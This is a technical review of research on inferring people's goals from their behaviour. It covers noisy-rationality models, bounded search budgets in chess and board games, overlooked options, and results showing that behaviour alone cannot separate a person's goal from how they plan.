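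Suppose the bottom reward is worth 1 point and the top one 4, and treat the trip as a single choice between them, with *β* = 1 and no discounting. The observer starts by giving each of the 25 combinations of whole-number rewards a probability of 1 in 25. Under the Boltzmann model, a person with the true rewards would go to the bottom only 5% of the time. After one trip to the bottom, the probability of the true combination drops to about 1 in 260. After three such trips it is about 1 in 66,000, so watching the walker for longer makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

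An observer who knew about the four-step limit would infer that the bottom reward is worth something but would conclude nothing about the top reward. That leaves 20 combinations, including the true one.

The harm also depends on *β*, which Chan and colleagues set at 10 for the comparison in the random worlds, a value that describes someone who almost never picks a clearly worse option. In the example above, an observer who assumed *β* = 0.1 would still give the true combination a probability of about 1 in 42 after three trips. But that observer would learn very little from anyone, including people who choose well.

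Short-sightedness can help an observer who knows about it infer the reward. On the same grid, a rational walker heads for a distant reward of 4 points whether the nearby one is worth 1 point or nothing, so its route doesn't reveal which. A walker who looks five steps ahead goes to the nearby reward only if it is worth something. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues varied how much a driver valued speed, with four possible settings. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars at every setting, so the observer's probability for the true setting stayed at one in four. Drivers who planned three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they valued speed enough, and the observer typically gave the true setting a probability of about one half.

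These results fit with the later ones by Hong and colleagues. If a walker always goes to the bottom and the model gives that a 5% chance, the divergence between them is about 3, which is very large. Hong and colleagues found that the harm shrinks as the model of the walker improves, and Chan and colleagues found signs of this too. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. So did an observer who attributed the walker's short-sightedness to heavy discounting when it was actually caused by a fixed limit on how far the walker looked ahead. This is encouraging for using a bounded planner, since a researcher is more likely to know that people search too little than to know exactly how much.

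All these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that experimenters can't choose which bias a volunteer has, or check what the volunteer really wants without making the assumptions they are trying to test. That is a strong reason to use simulations for studying preferences, but a weaker one for games, where the experimenter can assign the goal.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites both papers as reasons to model bias in the human feedback used to train AI systems. Some earlier methods lower *β* for every answer to a question that tends to mislead people. This also discounts the answers of people who were not misled, so the new method sets *β* according to the individual answer.

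*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) simulates a planner closer to the one in SIPS: a controller that plans ten steps ahead, takes one step and plans again. From eight of its moves, an observer infers what it is trying to minimise, then predicts what it would do if it planned only four steps ahead, or two. An observer who ignored the replanning had average errors of 0.33 and 0.79 in these two cases, while one who modelled it correctly had low errors.

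With 5% noise in the recorded moves, the correct planner's advantage nearly disappeared. Its errors were 0.14 and 0.35, compared with 0.18 and 0.34 for the wrong planner. Oddly, the wrong planner did better with noise than without, so the figures may depend a lot on which eight moves the observer saw. The test also measures prediction, not whether the observer recovered the true objective. Still, human behaviour is much noisier than this, and a better planner may make little difference with so few moves.

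### Options the person never considered

A limited search also means that people never consider some of their options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

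Freedman and colleagues simulated many such mismatches on grids with lava. Some were harmless on average when the lists were random. If the best option is on both the person's list and the robot's, the person picks it either way, and swapping the two lists turns any harm into an equal benefit, so the harms and benefits cancelled out.

The worst cases arose when the person hadn't thought of the best option and the robot's list also lacked some of the options the person had considered. Suppose someone knows only two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list contains that route and several better ones, but not the worse route the person rejected, the choice looks like the worst available. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long walks. The loss in these cases averaged 2.06 and reached almost 25 in one of them, compared with an average of 0.23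 when the robot's list included everything the person had considered.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list of options long enough to include at least those the person rejected. But a long list didn't help with the peanuts. The observer can instead simulate a bounded planner, whose search determines which routes it considers. The observer then doesn't have to write the list by hand, but does have to guess how far the person searched.

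## Chess and other board games: estimating how much a person computes

An observer can use someone's behaviour to estimate how far they search, as well as to infer their goal. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers the search budget and the goal together.

The first example is an agent in a maze with two stars, one orange and one blue. The agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but switches to the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, even though it is no longer than before. The Boltzmann-rational model can't explain the switch, because the true value of each action hasn't changed. A model with limited search can, and a helper who knew the limit could give the agent a hint at the start.

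### Averaging over possible budgets

As in SIPS, the simulated person draws a random search budget, but here they draw a new one before every action. The observer can't see the budget, so it averages over all the possible ones:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta, i) = \sum_{b} P(b \mid i)\; P(a \mid s, \theta, b)$$

*b* is the budget, *θ* is again the unknown part of the reward function, and *i* is a person or a group of similar people. *P(b | i)* is how often that person or group uses each budget. The last term is the probability that a search of that length leads to action *a* in state *s*. The researchers look for the *θ* and the budget probabilities that together make all the recorded actions most likely. In SIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the distribution of budgets themselves and used it for everyone.

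To avoid running a separate search for every budget in the sum, Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and return the best answer so far. A 100-step search includes all the shorter searches, so the observer can record what the person would have done after each step. This takes 100 steps in total, whereas separate searches for budgets of 1 to 100 steps would take 5,050.

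Suppose a museum visitor wants to see either the mummies or the clocks. On the floor plan, the mummies are just behind the left-hand door, but a wall blocks the way and the real route is through the right-hand door. The clocks are just behind the right-hand door, and the real route is through the left. Visitors who only glance at the plan choose the nearer door nine times in ten, while visitors who trace the route choose the correct door nine times in ten. This visitor goes left. If both goals and both kinds of search were equally likely beforehand, the observer gets these probabilities:

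| Her goal and search | Chance of going left | Probability once she does |
|---|---|---|
| Mummies, short search | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Mummies, long search | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Clocks, short search | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Clocks, long search | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The observer can nearly rule out two combinations but still gives each goal a probability of one half. More pairs of doors like this wouldn't help, which is a small case of the general ambiguity between goal and planner. It would help to see the visitor act when the observer already knows her goal. Suppose she was looking for the cloakroom earlier and walked into a dead end that catches 80% of people who search briefly and 20% of those who search longer. If she plans the same way each time, the probability that she searches briefly is now 80%, and her choice of the left-hand door makes it 74% likely that her goal is the mummies. If she had avoided the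 dead end, that probability would be only 26%.

### Mazes, colours and chess moves

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first two, the rival was a Boltzmann-rational model with its own fitted noise. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

| What the model predicted | Data from | Inferred budget | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in a maze | Simulated agents | 44% | 20% |
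| Colour a speaker meant (budgets by skill) | People | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour a speaker meant (budgets by difficulty) | People | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Next chess move (budgets by player's rating) | People | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Next chess move (budgets by opponent's rating) | People | 44.17% | 43.84% |
| Next chess move (budgets by time limit) | People | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The large gain in the mazes came under ideal conditions, because the observer assumed the same kind of search that the simulated agents used. The five agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead for the most valuable of five exits, and the observer recovered these budgets almost perfectly. The rival's 20% accuracy is easy to beat, since a random guess among four directions would be right 25% of the time. Although the task was to infer goals from routes, the researchers don't report how accurately the model recovered the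 value of each exit. They suggest that errors in those values account for all the wrong predictions, but the agents also chose their steps partly at random, so even a perfect model would have missed some.

The colour task used 46,994 rounds of a game between pairs of people. Both players see the same three colours, and the speaker describes one of them so that the listener can pick it out. A speaker who thinks literally calls a purple patch "purple". If another patch is also purple, a speaker who considers how the listener will interpret the word might say "blue". The budget is the number of steps of this reasoning. The colour task is the only one of the three in which people had a private intention that the researchers knew, so it comes closest to a test of goal inference. The inferred budget made no clear difference here. A model with no such reasoning scored 83.3%. The test set was about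 a tenth of the data, which gives each score a margin of about one percentage point, so the true scores could all be equal.

The budgets were more informative. The weakest pairs of players were best described as having a purely literal speaker, and stronger pairs as having a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who considered the listener. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the rounds by difficulty instead, speakers who considered the listener appeared only in the hardest rounds.

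The chess experiments used games from Lichess, a free chess website. A neural network first learned, from about six million human moves, which moves people tend to play and which positions tend to win. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard algorithm, then started from those likely moves, explored the promising ones further and revised its estimates as it went. The budget is the number of positions the search examined. The rival model used the same search but fitted how closely each group of players kept to the usual moves.

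The network alone predicted 42.06% of moves, and a fixed budget of 100 positions raised this to 43.64%. Inferring the budget improved on the rival method by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, or about 40 to 65 of the 12,040 test moves. It predicted more moves correctly in all three comparisons, but they used the same moves, so together they provide little more evidence than one comparison would.

The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as it should if it measures how much people think. But the link with the player's rating could also arise if strong players judge positions better without looking further ahead. The network learned a single way of judging positions from everybody's games, and the researchers then fitted only the budgets to each group, so the model can account for stronger play only with a larger budget.

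### Search depth in four-in-a-row

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) tried to separate deeper search from better judgement. They used a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished positions, but its patterns are much simpler than those of chess.

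Their model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with a gap. It explores the most promising line of play first, drops moves that look much worse than the best one, and stops searching at random. It also overlooks some patterns, as a distracted person would. Fitting the model to someone's moves gives three measures: how many moves ahead the main line of play reaches, how often the person overlooks a pattern, and how well the person judges positions.

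For 40 people who played each other, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves that were not used to fit it. That is far better than picking an empty square at random, but people's choices vary, so it is hard to say how close it is to the best possible score. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) estimates that upper limit with neural networks. The squares the model searched also correlated with the squares people looked at (0.54), and its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones (0.35).

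Thirty other people then practised over five sessions. Their ratings rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63% against their former selves, and their estimated planning depth grew by about one move. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, and found no improvement in how people judged positions. Attributing the whole gain to a larger search budget would have overestimated the effect of search by a factor of 2.5, and the budgets estimated for chess players may contain the same kind of error.

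A random sample of 1,000 people who played the game on their phones also planned more deeply and overlooked less with practice. In addition, they got better at judging positions, probably because they started out worse at it than the laboratory players.

To check that the depth estimate measures computation, the researchers gave 30 people time limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth was a little over half a move greater with 20 seconds than with 5, but the players didn't do any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra depth.

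Chess researchers have long disagreed about whether experts look further ahead or recognise more patterns. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) call the study by van Opheusden and colleagues a contribution to that debate. The two explanations may be connected. In a memory test, practised players were better at reconstructing patterns that matter in the game. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that someone who sees those patterns more clearly can examine more positions in the same time.

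The estimated depths of four to six moves are higher than players' own reports. The model often continues to search after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to change their minds. Adding a stopping rule of that kind lowered the estimates. Choices alone couldn't show exactly when people stop, but estimated depth increased with practice under every version of the rule tested. The method is therefore better for comparing how far people search than for counting how many moves ahead each person looks.

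Depth also depends on how well someone knows the task. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play unfamiliar board games once each. A model that looks one move ahead made their moves about 1.7 times as probable, on average, as a model that searches about five moves deep, like the one for experienced four-in-a-row players. The deeper model also evaluated positions in a more elaborate way, so depth may not explain the whole difference. Still, a budget estimated from practised players is a poor guide to beginners. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* that even the same person's look-ahead varies with what a problem demands.

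### Things a person leaves out

Two drivers can plan equally far ahead and still take different routes because one of them ignores the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate what kinds of object a person tends to leave out. They assume that people plan with a simplified picture of the situation, which contains a set of objects *C*:

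$$P(C) \propto \exp\big(V(C) - |C| + \text{bias}(C)\big)$$

*V(C)* is how well the person would really do if they planned as though nothing else existed. Each object costs one point of mental effort, and the bias is a habit of noticing or ignoring certain things. Someone from North Dakota may have learned to watch for ice, for example, while someone from southern California may not have. The observer doesn't know which objects the person considered, so it adds up the possibilities, just as Jacob and colleagues add up budgets:

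$$P(\text{route}) = \sum_{C} P(\text{route} \mid C)\, P(C)$$

Suppose that taking a patch of ice into account raises a driver's expected score from 84 to 90. After a one-point penalty for considering it, an unbiased driver takes the ice into account with odds of e⁵, or about 150 to 1. A bias of −10 reverses those odds. But if overlooking a parked car would lose 100 points, even a driver with a bias of −50 against parked cars will almost certainly consider it and drive like everybody else, so the observer can't detect the bias. For this reason, Banerjee and colleagues recovered biases about ice and traffic cones much better than biases about parked cars in a test with 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid.

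They also checked whether inverse reinforcement learning could explain a simulated driver who overlooks ice. The method could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how randomly the driver acted and how much they discounted the future. Its best imitation still sometimes failed to reach the destination, and it mostly used the first of two icy patches, while the original driver used both about equally. Treating the oversight as a preference therefore gave the wrong motive and predicted the behaviour badly.

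The larger test used ten real traffic scenes from Waymo, a company that makes self-driving cars. The driver being studied was a neural network, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The driver could see only one of these vehicles, and its biases influenced which one. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 artificial drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. As in the maze test, it inferred the biases using the same model that had produced the behaviour.

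Banerjee and colleagues say that validating the method on human behaviour is an important next step. Human drivers shift their attention as they drive, while the simulated drivers represented a scene the same way throughout. The observer also knew the reward function, so the test shows that the method can infer a driver's limits when the goal is known, but not that it can infer limits and goals together.

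### Tasks that tell different limits apart

The museum visitor's dead end was useful because short and long searchers behave differently there. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, look for such situations before anyone takes part. They simulate people with different limits in each candidate task and calculate how much the resulting behaviour would reduce the observer's uncertainty:

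$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{limits}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{limits} \mid \text{behaviour})\big]$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the observer knows the limits exactly. The second term is the average uncertainty left after the observer has watched someone do the task.

In the experiments, a simulated person sees a branching tree of hidden rewards, loses a point for each reward they uncover, and then chooses a path from the root to the end of a branch. The observer tries to infer whether the person plans one, two or three steps ahead. In a tree with two levels, all three kinds of planner behaved almost identically, so the observer was right one time in three, the rate expected from guessing. With five levels, it was right every time.

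That perfect score probably comes from very few cases. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of one third, which suggests the researchers used only one set of behaviour for each of the three kinds of planner. In their separate simulations of information gain, the observer was right 69% of the time with the five-level tree and 72% with a six-level one, still a large improvement over the shallow tree.

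Dubey and colleagues conclude that no single task is best for every purpose, partly because deep trees take more clicks. But one of their examples is doubtful. When memory was also unknown, the two-level tree seemed to identify without error the people who plan one step ahead and remember two rewards. Its accuracy over all six combinations of planning and memory was one in six, the score an observer would get by always naming that combination.

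These results come only from simulations, but van Opheusden and colleagues had already used the same idea with people. They selected four-in-a-row positions in which a player's choice between two moves would reveal as much as possible about their model's parameters. With parameters fitted to each person's ordinary games, the model predicted 58.6% of these choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy was low partly because the researchers had deliberately made the choices hard for both the players and the model.

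### When everyone is trying to win

An estimated computation budget is only meaningful for a particular kind of search, and the obvious choice in chess, the search used by a strong program such as Stockfish, fits people poorly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, limited Stockfish to 15 different search depths and tested how well each version predicted human moves. The stronger versions were generally better at predicting players of almost every level, including fairly weak ones, whom the shallow versions should have predicted best if weak players were like Stockfish with less search. Weak players apparently consider different moves from Stockfish and judge positions differently, so cutting its search short doesn't make it play like them.

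The same researchers trained a neural network called Maia on human games. Without any search, Maia predicted human moves much better than Stockfish did, and each of its nine versions did best on players near the level it had learned from. Most of the accuracy in the chess test by Jacob and colleagues also came from imitation, since their network alone accounted for 42 of the 44 points.

A later model, Allie, predicts people's moves without estimating how far they search. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, report that Allie predicted the move correctly 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Maia on the same positions. The 44% from the budget study isn't comparable, because it comes from different positions. Allie also predicts how long a person would think about each move, and one version searches longer where a person would think longer.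 That search is meant to match the strength of its opponents, not to find out how they plan.

None of these chess scores tests goal inference, because the observer is given both players' goal, which is to win. To test it, an experimenter could secretly ask some players to force a draw or to lose as quickly as possible, and then see whether an observer that estimates their budgets can infer each player's goal.

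Results from the new board games suggest that this would be difficult. Collins and colleagues' one-move model did comparatively poorly on the few games in which the first player to complete a line loses, though it fitted most of the others well. A model that describes people well when they pursue one goal may therefore describe them badly when they pursue another. This matters when the observer is unsure of someone's goal and can't assume that all the players want to win.

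## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal both goal and planner

A chess player who wants to lose, but is bad at losing, can make the same moves as one who wants to win. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves the general case, that any behaviour fits any goal if the observer allows for every possible planner.

In the easiest version of the task, the observer knows the rules of the world and what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn from watching. It only has to split that behaviour into a reward function and a planner. A planner can be any rule, however foolish, that turns a reward function into behaviour.

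### Three explanations for one habit

Suppose a path forks and a man always goes left. Armstrong and Mindermann don't use this example, but these explanations follow the pattern of their proof:

| The man's planner | What he wants | What he does | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | To go left | Goes left | Keep the left path clear |
| Picks the worst option | To go right | Goes left | Steer him to the right |
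| Goes left whatever he wants | Anything, or nothing | Goes left | Has no reason to do either |

A left turn has a probability of one under all three explanations. An observer who initially assigns them probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% will therefore hold the same probabilities after watching 10,000 walks.

In the general proof, we take any behaviour and any reward function, and define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Together, the planner and the reward function fit the behaviour, so the behaviour can't rule out that reward function.

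A helper still has to choose an action. Suppose the path the man wants is worth 1 point to him and the other is worth −1. A helper that sends him the wrong way leaves him 2 points worse off than the right way would, and one that tosses a coin leaves him 1 point worse off on average, whichever path he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that no strategy can guarantee much better than the coin toss, because for any strategy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

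### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

A planner that goes left whatever the man wants seems contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a man does in his life is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit his behaviour become such a program when we add a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 50 bits, the pair must take at least 999,950 bits, because otherwise the pair and the instruction together would be a shorter program for his behaviour. Now put the million-bit program inside a planner that ignores rewards, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere. If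 this wrapping also takes 50 bits, the resulting pair is 1,000,050 bits long, so no other pair can be more than 100 bits shorter. The figures are made up, but the wrapping is short in any ordinary programming language.

The man's behaviour also fits a reward function that gives him a point for whatever he was going to do anyway, paired with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Under this pair, he counts as perfectly rational even when he trips over the kerb, because tripping earns him the point. Simplicity also fails to separate any sensible pair from one in which the person wants the opposite and always pursues the opposite of what they want, because a program that picks the smallest number is about as short as one that picks the largest.

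But 100 bits is a large advantage. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so even a ten-bit advantage gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the prior could still strongly favour it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is not among the shortest. They reason that a sensible pair has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad those mistakes are, and that this takes more information than the behaviour contains. In an experiment they give as an example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full record of behaviour includes what each person would pay after seeing each number, but not what the chocolate is really worth to them.

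The conjecture seems plausible, but the argument depends on it more than the paper's title suggests. Whether it holds also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but only if they already knew the pair. Favouring programs that run quickly doesn't help either, because a planner that ignores rewards takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself.

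### What the proof leaves open

Every planner-goal pair that fits the man's behaviour predicts it perfectly, so the proof doesn't prevent an observer from predicting him in situations the observer already knows about. But real observers see only part of what someone does, and a similar ambiguity arises in new situations.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI agents, even when the agent is optimal and the observer can see its decisions and how well they turn out. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works. A hospital then wants to use it for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier results. Under one model, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for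 80%. Under the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so it can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

The proof doesn't make all explanations equally plausible. People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation alone. One is that someone who fails to reach a goal may still have wanted it.

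A bounded planner is one such assumption, and human judges seem to make a similar one. The proof depends on the planner being free to vary, so it no longer applies once the observer fixes the planner. Going to the locked storeroom is then more likely under some goals than others.

### Learning the planner from behaviour

Even infinite data can't reveal a person's true reward function if their planner could be anything, because either something in the reward function or a bias in the planner could explain any action. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for this point. His 2015 post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* argues against the common machine learning response to a poor model, which is to collect more data.

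With unlimited data, an observer would know what the woman in the corridor does on every possible morning, including the mornings when a colleague reminds her about the lock. The observer still wouldn't know which of her walks were mistakes. Imitating her doesn't require knowing this, but a machine needs to know it if it is supposed to do better than she does by bringing her the key.

Shah and colleagues tried to find out how little an observer needs to assume about a person's planning to infer their goals. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes only random errors can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. An observer who assumes that the student cares mostly about immediate rewards may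 infer that the student loves writing late at night, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks is not enough to identify both their goal and their planner, because someone who always does the best thing for one goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. It can help to assume also that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person plans close to optimally.

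The observer's planner was a neural network that can learn to plan. The data were 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven reward or penalty squares. In one version, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other version, no rewards were known, so they first trained the network to imitate optimal agents and then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together.

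The simulated people were either optimal or had one of five biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or giving in to a reward on the way. Each of these six types also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The researchers then let an optimal planner act on the inferred rewards and measured what share of the available reward it earned. These are the averages:

| Observer's planner | Six types without noise | Six types with noise | All twelve |
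|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that started near optimal, then learned | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal people | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner therefore improved on the better fixed assumption by about ten percentage points when the observer knew some rewards, and by about seven when it knew none. Shah and colleagues say that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner is much larger than this benefit. That is true for the people without noise, where the exact planner scored 96% even though it was the wrong model for five of the six types. With noisy people, the exact planner did far worse than the networks that learned.

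In these grids, misjudging the noise did much more harm than misjudging the bias. The researchers suggest that an observer who assumes optimality can do well if the person eventually reaches the best square, which most of their simulated people presumably did. The short-sighted type is the closest to a bounded planner. Without noise, learning the planner did not improve the score for this type. The learned planners scored 81% and 83%, and the network that assumed optimality scored 83%. With noise, the best learned planner scored 96%, compared with 91% for the Boltzmann-rational network.

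One version of the network, which the researchers expected to fail, learned the planner and rewards together without starting near optimal. Planning with its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the available reward. Yet it correctly predicted an optimal agent's moves in grids with new walls 72% of the time, more often than any other version. The exact planner was right only 26% of the time, although planning with its inferred rewards for that agent earned 98%. The prediction scores are hard to interpret because many squares have several equally good moves, but a researcher who chose among these methods by prediction accuracy would have picked one whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

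### Which planner errors do no harm

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Nobody has such an account, so they try to work out which errors an observer can tolerate.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge an inferred reward function by two standards. The looser one requires the same actions to be best under the inferred function as under the true one. The stricter one requires both functions to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour can't guarantee meeting either standard if that assumption is wrong in any way.

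The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates more error about the person's planner. An observer who uses it will still identify the best actions as long as the person, in every situation, takes those actions most often and has some chance of taking each of the others, however they divide their mistakes among the worse actions. To get the whole ranking right, the observer can be wrong only about *β*, which sets how reliably the person picks better options.

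Simple models fare better than the corridor example suggests. With the settings Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, a bounded planner who wants the toolbox starts towards the locked storeroom about one time in eight and towards the key otherwise. Going towards the key is the best action at that point and still the most common one, so the mistake does no harm. But if most people standing next to the storeroom try the door before they think of the key, a Boltzmann-rational observer will infer that trying a locked door is the best action there.

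The guarantee also assumes that the observer knows how often the person takes each action in every situation, which nobody can learn from watching one walk down the corridor. It covers only the environment in which the observer watched the person. If somebody removes the lock, the inferred reward function may lead to the wrong action, even if the observer assumed the right planner.

Errors about discounting are worse. In 2022 Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor removes the guarantee for nearly all natural planner models, but they expected a small error to leave the recommended actions roughly right. Their later analysis showed that even a small error can make those actions substantially wrong when every reward function is possible.

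The same result provably holds for errors about how the world works. Suppose someone can cross a frozen pond, with a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of falling and losing 90. On average they gain nothing, so they don't care whether they cross. An observer who thinks that people fall 11% of the time calculates an average loss of 1 point. Larger gains and losses would make this error larger, as with a wrong discount factor. These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show how often real people have preferences that cancel out so neatly.

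Most of this work assumes that people discount exponentially, at the same rate for every step of delay. Evans and colleagues' Alice, who plans to eat at the vegetarian café and then gives in to donuts, does not discount this way. Skalse and Abate left open whether their result on discount factors has a counterpart for people like her. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines the related question of how ambiguous such people's rewards are.

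### The same problem in economics

Economists have long used the choices people make over time, such as when to replace a car, to estimate what those people want. According to Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey, economists face the same ambiguity about rewards as machine learning researchers.

The formula that both fields use for choices makes the problem easy to see. Let *P(a | s)* be the observed probability of choice *a* in situation *s*, and let *δ* be the discount factor. Choose any numbers at all for *V(s)*, the value of being in each situation, and set the reward to

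$$r(s,a) = \log P(a \mid s) + V(s) - \delta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where *s'* is the situation that follows. The total value of a choice is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which here comes to log *P(a | s)* + *V(s)*. The formula makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of this total. Since *V(s)* is the same for every choice in that situation, it cancels out and leaves exactly the observed probabilities. So every discount factor fits, and for each one there are infinitely many reward functions.

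Suppose a driver is equally likely to replace an old car or keep it. Replacing it costs 5 points now, and the benefit comes next year. If the driver's discount factor is 0.9, the benefit must be worth about 5.6 points, but if it is 0.5, the benefit must be worth 10. Either way, a tax cut worth 1 point today would raise the chance of replacement from 50% to 73%. A rebate worth 1 point next year would raise it to 71% if the discount factor is 0.9, but only to 62% if it is 0.5. An economist who has only seen choices made without the rebate can't tell which forecast is right.

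An economist can get a unique answer by fixing the discount factor in advance and setting the reward for keeping the car to zero at every age. Both steps are assumptions that may affect the forecasts, and they matter most when a government wants to try a new policy. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data provide little information about the effects of lower rates. The researchers therefore estimated what drivers wanted and simulated their response to a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax.

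The economists' problem is milder than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof because economists don't consider planners that do the worst thing or ignore rewards. Even so, they can't work out what people want just by assuming a general type of planner.

### What assigned goals can settle

An experimenter can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour by telling people what to achieve. If the man at the fork agrees to go right and then does so, we can rule out that he goes left whatever he wants, or that he always does the opposite of what he wants. This is why researchers could count right and wrong answers in the tests on human puzzle players, and why Shah and colleagues' network learned more from tasks with known rewards.

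Assigning goals also lets experimenters test the planner directly, by counting how many people go to the locked door first and comparing that number with the model's prediction. The main weakness is that volunteers also have their own goals. Someone told to collect the blue gem may also want to finish quickly or try out the doors, and an observer could mistake this for bad planning.

To apply the result to people's own goals, the observer must assume that they plan the same way outside the experiment. Suppose that in the laboratory 60% of people told to fetch a toolbox go straight to the locked storeroom, compared with 2% of those told to go to their post. At work, people who need a toolbox may remember the lock more often, and people on their way to their post may wander. If the real rates are 20% and 10%, an observer using the laboratory rates will be 97% sure that the woman wants the toolbox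 when it should be only 67% sure.

Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a person's planner stays the same across tasks, because people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. The assumption is reasonable for a new maze with familiar doors and keys. It is close to a guess for how someone chooses a career, and experimenters cannot test it there by assigning people careers.

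### Short lists and many tasks

A short list of possible goals rules out many strange explanations, such as that a man wants to do whatever he was going to do anyway, but it doesn't separate the goal from the planner. The man at the fork has only two possible goals, and both still fit his behaviour. The observer also has to restrict the planner. For example, if the observer assumes that the man takes the better path more often than the worse one, only one of the goals fits.

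Once the planner is restricted, a list of possible goals can make errors about the planner less harmful. Skalse and Abate note that if the reward function rewards only one kind of step, such as picking up the blue gem, a wrong discount factor doesn't affect which actions are best. The quickest route to the gem is best however patient the player is.

People's real values rarely have this form. The woman in the corridor may want to get the toolbox, be back before a meeting and avoid disturbing the receptionist. How she trades these off depends on how she values the future, so the discount factor matters again. Her real goal also has to be on the list of possible goals. This is plausible if a robot only needs to know which cup somebody is reaching for, but much less plausible if it needs to know what would make their life go well.

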